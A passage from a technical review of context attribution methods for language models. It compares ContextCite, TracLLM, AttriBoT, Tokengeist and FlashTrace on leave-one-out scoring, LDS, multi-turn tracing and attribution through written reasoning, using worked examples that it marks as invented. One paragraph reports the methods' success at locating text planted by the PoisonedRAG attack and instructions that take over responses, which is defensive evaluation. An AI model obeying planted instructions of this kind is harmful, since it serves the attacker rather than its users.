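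Additivity should fail when passages duplicate each other or when the response needs them jointly. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. If two passages both state that a television series returns on 22 April, removing only one changes little. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, the model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie.

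The table assigns invented log-probabilities to the two cases. It uses log-probabilities for the linear fit as well, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Duplicate passages | Jointly necessary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability with both | −1 | −1 |
| With only one | −1 | −9 |
| With neither | −9 | −9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of the two scores | 0 | 16 |
| Fall when both go | 8 | 8 |
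| Weight of each in a linear fit | 4 | 4 |

Leave-one-out scores add up to far too little for duplicates and to double the correct total for jointly necessary passages. The linear fit gets the total right in both cases because it averages over ablations with and without the other passage. But this averaging also gives the two cases identical weights, so a user can't tell from the weights whether removing one passage would change the answer. The LDS wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.82 in both columns when calculated over the four possible combinations.

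Adding each passage alone to an empty context would separate the two cases. It raises the log-probability by 8 for a duplicate and by 0 for a passage that needs the other. In general, the gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate ones is

$$\text{gap}=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(1,1)-f(0,0),$$

where $f(1,0)$ is the log-probability with only the first passage present. The gap is 8 for the duplicates and −8 for the jointly necessary pair. A high correlation between paragraphs and their sentences, like the one for HotpotQA, suggests that such gaps are small within most paragraphs. It has little bearing on passages in different paragraphs that repeat each other, which are common in search results.

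Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John. Some of the measured effect of the deleted sentence then comes from the false statement that the deletion created.

### Longer contexts

Doubling the number of passages in a text roughly quadruples the compute needed for exact leave-one-out scoring, because there are twice as many deletions to test and each run of the model processes about twice as much text. Reusing stored computations for the text before each deletion saves about half of this compute, but doubling the passages still roughly quadruples the total.

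TracLLM searches for the $K$ most important passages instead of scoring every passage individually. It divides the text into $2K$ groups, scores each group, discards the lower-scoring half and splits each remaining group in two. It repeats this until each group holds one passage. With $K=5$ and 200 passages, the groups shrink from 20 passages to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, so scoring them by leave-one-out takes about 60 deletions. With 2,000 passages, it takes about 90.

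The search can discard an important passage early. If two groups contain the same fact, removing either has little effect, so a leave-one-out search may discard both. Wang and colleagues therefore also use Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a passage to different sets of other passages. They found that a plain average can understate a passage's importance, because the passage about Alice and Bob helps only when the one about Bob and Charlie is already present. So they average only the largest gains, for example the top 20 per cent, and take the highest score when several methods disagree. This makes it easier to find a responsible passage, but the scores no longer estimate the average effect of removing it.

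Much of the evaluation of these methods tests whether they can find text that an attacker has planted. On Natural Questions, TracLLM found 89 per cent of the malicious texts inserted by the PoisonedRAG attack. On a similar task, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. This ability is useful, and the experimenters know the correct answer because they planted the text. But the test is easier than the LDS, since a planted instruction that takes over the response should have an unusually large effect.

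Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured accuracy on several data sets with texts of different lengths. For ContextCite and Llama 3 8B, the LDS was 0.97 on TyDi QA (166 sentences), 0.89 on Natural Questions (103), 0.87 on HotpotQA (42), 0.94 on CNN DailyMail (32) and 0.83 on the search questions of MS MARCO (36). The lengths in parentheses are averages from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' samples of these data sets. The data set with the longest texts had the highest score, so these results show no sign of the decline that Der and colleagues found for features in longer conversations.

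This is weak evidence about length, because the kind of question differs between data sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used fairly short texts, including only inputs that fit into a window of 8,192 tokens. A better experiment would keep the question and the relevant passages the same, add increasing amounts of unrelated text, and calculate the LDS at each length.

### Each method does best on its own test

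Trinh and colleagues' results also show that the ranking of methods depends on the test. The table gives their figures for Qwen 3 8B. TokenShapley, the fourth method, scores tokens using the model's internal activations and a search for similar examples.

| Method | TyDi QA: top-1 drop | TyDi QA: LDS | HotpotQA: top-1 drop | HotpotQA: LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.7 | 0.96 | 45.2 | 0.87 |
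| AttriBoT | 99.8 | 0.94 | 92.2 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 50.2 | 0.76 | 88.7 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 49.8 | 0.56 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

AttriBoT has the largest top-1 drops and ContextCite the highest LDS, as Trinh and colleagues say is to be expected. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one passage, which the top-1 drop measures, and ContextCite fits its scores to random ablations, which the LDS also uses. By the matching principle, neither column alone is enough to show which method is better in general.

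No method can produce a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out scores, because those scores rank passages by that drop. For Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA, however, ContextCite's drop was 64.2 and AttriBoT's only 38.9. The gap must therefore come from AttriBoT's approximations or from some difference in how the researchers ran the methods.

### When the model could answer without the text

A passage may repeat something the model learned in training. For example, if the model learned that an older version of a programming library had a certain function, deleting the sentence that mentions the function will hardly affect the answer. The sentence gets a score near zero, just like an irrelevant one, even though it supports the answer.

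Trinh and colleagues gave models new knowledge by fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They asked the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six relevant segments of text. Three segments came from the fine-tuning collection and three from a collection not used for fine-tuning. They compared the attribution scores before and after fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, scores fell for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the response's probability, while TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The rankings changed with all four methods. The researchers compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning using an overlap score that gives the most weight to the top places and equals 1 for identical rankings. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across three models. Two random orderings of six segments would score about 0.3 on average, so the lowest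 overlap was close to chance.

Some of this change may be unrelated to knowledge, because fine-tuning alters a model in many ways, and even a small alteration can reorder the six segments if their scores are similar. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much fine-tuning itself changes the rankings. Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for what a model learns in its original training, as the researchers acknowledge.

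They also tried to use the scores to tell which segments the fine-tuned model had already learned. They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any text and that the original model got wrong. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and no choice of threshold helped much.

The top-$k$ drop and the LDS can't detect this problem because both treat the effect of removal as the ground truth. If removing a passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, a score of 0.1 is right by that standard. Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful, but that depends on what a score is supposed to mean. A low score correctly predicts what happens when the text is missing, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a sign that the passage doesn't support the answer, for example when choosing which sources to cite.

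Prior knowledge can also lower the LDS even when the method is sound. When the text hardly affects the response, the probabilities under different ablations are nearly equal, and their order is mostly noise. This may explain the lowest correlation in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' random examples, 0.37, where the logit varied by only about 3, compared with tens or hundreds in most of the others.

Trinh and colleagues propose measuring correct answers as well. They check what share of the improvement from the full context the model keeps when it has only the top-ranked segments, and what share it loses when those segments are removed. Qwen 3 32B kept all of the improvement with only TracLLM's top three segments, but lost only 44 per cent of it when those three were removed. The other three segments evidently contained much of the same information, which neither result alone would have shown.

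### What passage scores can say about features

An accurate passage score measures the total effect of a passage through every route in the model, so it can't show which features carried the effect. In AttriBoT, a model with 1 billion parameters gave sentence scores that correlated at 0.88 with those of a model 70 times larger. The two models' internal features presumably differ a great deal, so many different mechanisms can produce nearly the same passage scores.

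Passage ablation can still expose errors in a feature graph. Der and colleagues used feature weights to give each of the 12 paragraphs in their system prompt a share of the influence on the answer. If the paragraph with the assistant's name accounts for a fifth of the influence on an answer about carbonara, removing it should make that answer noticeably less likely. Testing all 12 paragraphs would take 13 forward passes per question, one with the full prompt and 12 with a different paragraph removed each time, or 104 passes for their eight questions.

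If removing the paragraph didn't change the answer, the weights could be wrong, but the paragraph might also repeat something elsewhere in the prompt or something the model learned in training. The researchers could check for repetition by removing the paragraph along with any others that repeat its content. To check whether the model had learned the answer in training, they could replace the name with an invented one, which it can't have learned, and measure the paragraph's effect on the new answer.

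## What happens when influence passes through earlier turns?

An early turn can matter a great deal to an answer but get a low attribution score because a later turn repeats its content. Suppose a user describes a medical history in turn 1, the assistant summarises it in turn 2, and turn 3 is the assistant's answer to a question about it. An attribution method gives turn 2 a share of 0.9 of the answer and turn 1 a share of 0.1. If the assistant wrote the summary entirely from turn 1, turn 1's direct share is 0.1, but its total share is

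$$0.1 + 0.9\times 1.0 = 1.0 .$$

If only 0.6 of the summary came from turn 1 and the rest from a system prompt, turn 1's total share would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64. Total shares overlap, so adding turn 1's to turn 2's would count the same influence twice.

### Two deletion tests

Each share has its own matching intervention. For the direct share, the experimenter deletes turn 1, keeps the words of turn 2, and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. For the total share, the experimenter deletes turn 1 and also has the model write turn 2 again. If $R$ is the answer and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the turns, then

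$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct}&=\log p(R\mid T_1,T_2)-\log p(R\mid T_2),\\
\text{total}&=\mathbb{E}_{T_2'\sim p(\cdot\mid T_1)}\log p(R\mid T_1,T_2')-\mathbb{E}_{T_2''\sim p(\cdot)}\log p(R\mid T_2'').
\end{aligned}$$

Measuring the total effect means comparing two sets of regenerated turns, one written with turn 1 in place and one without it. Both sets must be regenerated because new wording in turn 2 can make the original answer less likely even when turn 1 is still there. The numbers in the table are invented.

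| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Original | −1 |
| Deleted | Original | −1.5 |
| Present | Regenerated | −2 |
| Deleted | Regenerated | −9 |

Turn 1's direct effect is 0.5 and its total effect is 7. A method that gives turn 1 a low score does well on the fixed-text test and badly on the regeneration test, and a method that gives it a high score does the reverse. Someone who wants to remove turn 1 to save space needs the direct effect, while someone tracing where a claim came from needs the total effect.

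*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* draws the same distinction for steps of written reasoning, and keeps the later text fixed because regenerating it takes far more compute. After one step is deleted, a single run of the model shows the effect on every later step. A trace of 50 steps therefore needs about 50 runs to cover all 1,225 pairs of steps.

Der and colleagues also kept the text fixed in their feature interventions. The vectors they added could change the model's activations at the words of an intermediate turn, but not the words themselves. Their turn-level weights therefore leave out any influence an early turn had by shaping what the assistant wrote next.

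### Tracing a claim back turn by turn

Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give an example from a conversation with an airline's assistant. In turn 28 the assistant tells a customer travel insurance will provide a full refund. That claim depends on turn 24, where the assistant decided the customer was eligible. That decision depends on the customer's health reason for cancelling, in turn 23, and on a database record in turn 9. A single attribution pass gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance.

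Their method, Tokengeist, repeats the attribution backwards. It uses an existing method to score every earlier sentence for its influence on the claim, gives each turn the score of its best sentence, and keeps the top three turns. What happens next depends on who wrote the turn:

- At a user message or system prompt, the trace stops.
- At a tool result, such as a database record, the trace moves to the assistant turn that called the tool.
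- At an assistant turn, the turn's whole text becomes the next thing to explain, using only the turns before it.

The trace runs for up to eight steps. Tokengeist then removes any link that scores less than 85 per cent of the strongest link from the same turn. The remaining links form a graph of which turns depend on which. Tokengeist doesn't multiply scores along a path, so it doesn't estimate a total share like the 1.0 above.

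Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 pieces of text from 685 conversations, with chains of up to 17 steps between a claim and its source. They tested Tokengeist on 3,592 of these pieces and used the rest to choose its settings. Source recall is the share of the original sources that a trace reaches. Across four models and two collections of conversations, source recall was 11–38 per cent for a single pass and 82–94 per cent for Tokengeist, with attention averaged over all heads as the scoring method. The table gives averages over the four models. Edge F1 combines the share of a method's predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links it finds.

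| Method | Source recall, ConFETTI | Source recall, TauBench | Edge F1, ConFETTI | Edge F1, TauBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, single pass | 33.7 | 15.4 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| Attention, single pass plus tool links | 52.0 | 16.2 | 56.7 | 30.4 |
| Attention, Tokengeist | 91.9 | 86.9 | 70.3 | 52.5 |
| Text similarity, single pass | 58.5 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| Text similarity, Tokengeist | 80.7 | 76.5 | 37.4 | 14.7 |

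The second row adds only the fixed link from a tool result to the turn that called the tool. On TauBench, where the chains are longer, this link barely helps find the sources, so nearly all of that gain comes from tracing through assistant turns.

Text similarity, in the last row, compares the meanings of sentences and uses nothing from inside the model, yet with recursion it reaches more than three quarters of the sources. High source recall therefore doesn't show that a method measures what influenced the model. Some of the gain from recursion may also come from the stopping rule, because traces end at user messages and system prompts, and the original sources are turns of the same kind. A trace that picked earlier turns at random would show how much the stopping rule contributes.

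The distance in turns between claim and source seems to contribute to single-pass failures about as much as the number of steps between them, which Tang and colleagues consider the main cause. When a source was one step from the claim and within four turns of it, single-pass attention found it 65 per cent of the time on ConFETTI and 59 per cent on TauBench. These rates fell to 30 and 21 per cent for sources two or three steps away but still within four turns, and to 32 and 19 per cent for sources one step away but at least ten turns back.

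Tracing also helps find the source of errors. One customer asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to only the hotel, but the assistant cancelled the flight too. The correct trace leads to the first request, which shows a reviewer what the assistant acted on. With averaged attention as the attribution method, recursion raised the F1 score for finding the source of such errors from 0.16 to 0.66.

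### What the annotations can establish

To build the reference graphs, GPT-5.4 chose the pieces of text to explain, and four GPT models independently drew a graph for each. Tang and colleagues usually adopted as the reference a graph that contained the same turns as at least one of the others. One author judged 52 cases, mostly ones where the models disagreed, without knowing which model had drawn which graph. Three authors also reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's first graphs and accepted 95, some with minor issues.

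The annotation prompt told the models to include a turn only if its content was "causally necessary" for the later one. But the models labeled turns only by reading the conversation, and nobody deleted a turn to check whether the later one changed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with an annotation standard, not with the model's internal causal graph.

They don't report deleting the traced turns to validate the traces. One of their scoring methods, ContextCite, masks sentences and measures the effect on the probability of the target text, but they compare its results with the annotations too. In a single pass, it found only 38 to 41 per cent of the sources on ConFETTI. One likely reason is that masking an early source has little effect while later turns that repeat it remain. If so, the source's low score correctly reflects its effect when the later turns are kept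 fixed, even though the annotations count it as a miss. Some misses may also come from ContextCite's fit, which had only 64 ablations for a median of 77 sentences and sets many weights to zero.

Tang and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the regeneration test but had a different purpose. GPT-4.1 had written the assistant's turns in TauBench, so the attention scores came from models processing text they hadn't written. The researchers had two of their models rewrite those turns, and recursion still helped. On ConFETTI, recursion raised Llama-3.1-8B's edge F1 on its own text from 52.5 with a single pass to 83.0. But the researchers didn't delete any sources, and they selected rewritten turns that stayed close to the originals.

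The rewriting also shows why the regeneration test is difficult in long conversations. The models reproduced only 44 to 51 per cent of the tool calls, even with up to eight attempts each. If a regenerated turn calls a different tool, the recorded result no longer fits and the user's next message may not fit either, so an experimenter would have to simulate both.

### Reasoning that absorbs the prompt's share

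The same problem arises inside a single long response, because a model that reasons in writing draws its answer largely from that reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen-3 8B on questions that required several facts from a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the final answer's attribution rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent.

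They also checked what percentage of the relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top tenth of all prompt tokens. It was 26 per cent when the model answered directly and below 10 per cent when it reasoned first, which is no better than a random order. Since this ranking leaves out the reasoning tokens, the drop means that the order of the prompt tokens became less informative, in addition to the prompt getting a smaller share.

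Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by scoring how much each generated sentence is influenced by every sentence before it, including earlier reasoning. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so the scores for each generated sentence add to 1. They then add up the influence along all paths, as Ameisen and colleagues did for features. This can reverse the ranking of two prompt sentences, as in an invented example.

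| Influence on | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Answer, direct | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Answer, total | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Sentence 2 has four times the direct influence of sentence 1, but sentence 1 has nearly three times the total influence (0.02 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74). The total scores of the prompt sentences always add up to 1, so the method would attribute the answer entirely to the prompt even if the model had answered from what it learned in training.

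To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz blanked out prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured the probability of the original output each time. A better ranking makes the probability fall sooner, which gives a smaller area under the curve. They used this area and a variant that also depends on the sizes of the scores. Adding the graph improved the average result in all 120 comparisons, which covered five scoring methods, four models and three data sets. The average improvement was 11 to 16 per cent, but some gains were negligible, such as from 0.185 to 0.184.

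They also used maths questions padded with irrelevant sentences, and measured what percentage of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the attribution. With deletion-based scores for Llama 3 8B, the graph raised this figure from 26 to 44 per cent, so the method still gave most of the relevant sentences too much or too little credit.

### A faster way to trace long reasoning

Scoring every reasoning token separately is slow. For a target of $M$ tokens in a context of $N$, the cost is $O(M\cdot N)$. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, reduces it by treating the whole target as one unit. Through an attention head, source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij}v_j$ to target token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and the vector $v_j$ is the same for every target. Its contribution to the whole target is therefore

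$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}v_j = v_j\sum_i\alpha_{ij},$$

so the method needs to compute $v_j$ only once. Pan and colleagues give the cost as $O(N)$. More exactly, if $D$ is the length of the vectors, the cost per layer falls from $O(M\cdot N\cdot D)$ to $O(N(M+D))$, because the method still has to add up the attention weights. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and the fastest alternative over 38 minutes.

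After scoring the answer, FlashTrace makes another pass with the reasoning as its target, weighting each reasoning token by its score from the first pass. If $\rho_0$ is the share that the reasoning received in that first pass, the final scores for the prompt are

$$w=w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}}+\rho_0\,w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} .$$

Suppose the first pass assigns 0.9 of the influence to the reasoning and 0.1 to the prompt, and the second pass splits the reasoning's share, with 0.7 of it going to earlier reasoning and 0.3 to the prompt. The prompt ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the other 0.63 stays assigned to earlier reasoning. Pan and colleagues used only one extra pass in their main experiments, so their scores are better suited to ranking parts of the prompt than to estimating total shares.

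FlashTrace extends IFR, a single-pass method, and improves on it more in some tests than in others. When a model had to follow a variable through ten assignments, FlashTrace raised the share of relevant tokens ranked in the top tenth from 15.5 to 51.4 per cent. The area in the deletion test (lower is better) barely improved, from 0.153 to 0.143. On MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps, the area fell from 0.146 to 0.128. Tracing every reasoning token did slightly better, at 0.116, but took 11.2 seconds, compared with 0.72 for FlashTrace.

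Pan and colleagues' deletion test doesn't measure either of the two effects defined earlier. They measure the probability of the original reasoning $T$ and answer $O$ together, given the prompt $I$:

$$\log p(T,O\mid I)=\log p(T\mid I)+\log p(O\mid I,T).$$

The last term is the fixed-text test of the answer. The term before it measures how much the prompt influenced the reasoning, without requiring the model to reason again. But it counts every word of the reasoning, including words that don't affect the answer. If the prompt asks the model to reason in French, deleting that instruction makes the French reasoning much less likely, although the model might still reach the same answer. Good results on this test are therefore only weak evidence that a method finds what determined the answer.

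### How errors spread backwards

In a recursive trace, an error near the answer carries back to the earlier turns. If a method gives turn 2 a share of 0.9 when the correct share is 0.6, it overstates by half the influence that earlier turns have through turn 2. Errors in choosing links also accumulate. The average chain in TauBench has about seven links, and a method that picks the right link nine times in ten gets all seven right only 48 per cent of the time. Tokengeist follows several links at each step, so it can still reach the right source by a partly wrong route. This may be why its source recall on TauBench was 87 per cent although its edge F1 was only 52.5.

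Multiplication can also inflate the scores. If every weight is twice as large as it should be, a path of five steps is 32 times too strong. Walker and Ewetz saw scores explode when they stopped scaling them to add up to 1, and negative scores then flipped signs or cancelled real influence. With deletion-based scores for Qwen 3 14B, the graph with scaling reduced the area in the deletion test from 0.179 to 0.139. Without scaling, the area was 0.183, slightly worse than with no graph. Scaling limits the size of the scores, but it can't correct a link to the wrong sentence.

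A trace can be wrong even when each of its links is accurate. Suppose most of turn 2 summarises turn 1, but one sentence comes from a web search, and the answer uses only that sentence. Turn 1 influenced most of turn 2, and turn 2 influenced the answer, but turn 1 did not influence the answer. Tokengeist can make this error because it explains the whole text of each intermediate turn. FlashTrace reduces the risk by giving more weight to the reasoning tokens that mattered for the answer.

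Recursion can also credit a source that the model didn't need. Turn 1 might state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and turn 2 might repeat it. A trace from the answer through turn 2 would correctly lead back to turn 1, where the statement first appeared in the conversation. But if the experimenter deleted turn 1 and had the model rewrite turn 2, the model would probably still name Canberra, because it learned that in training.
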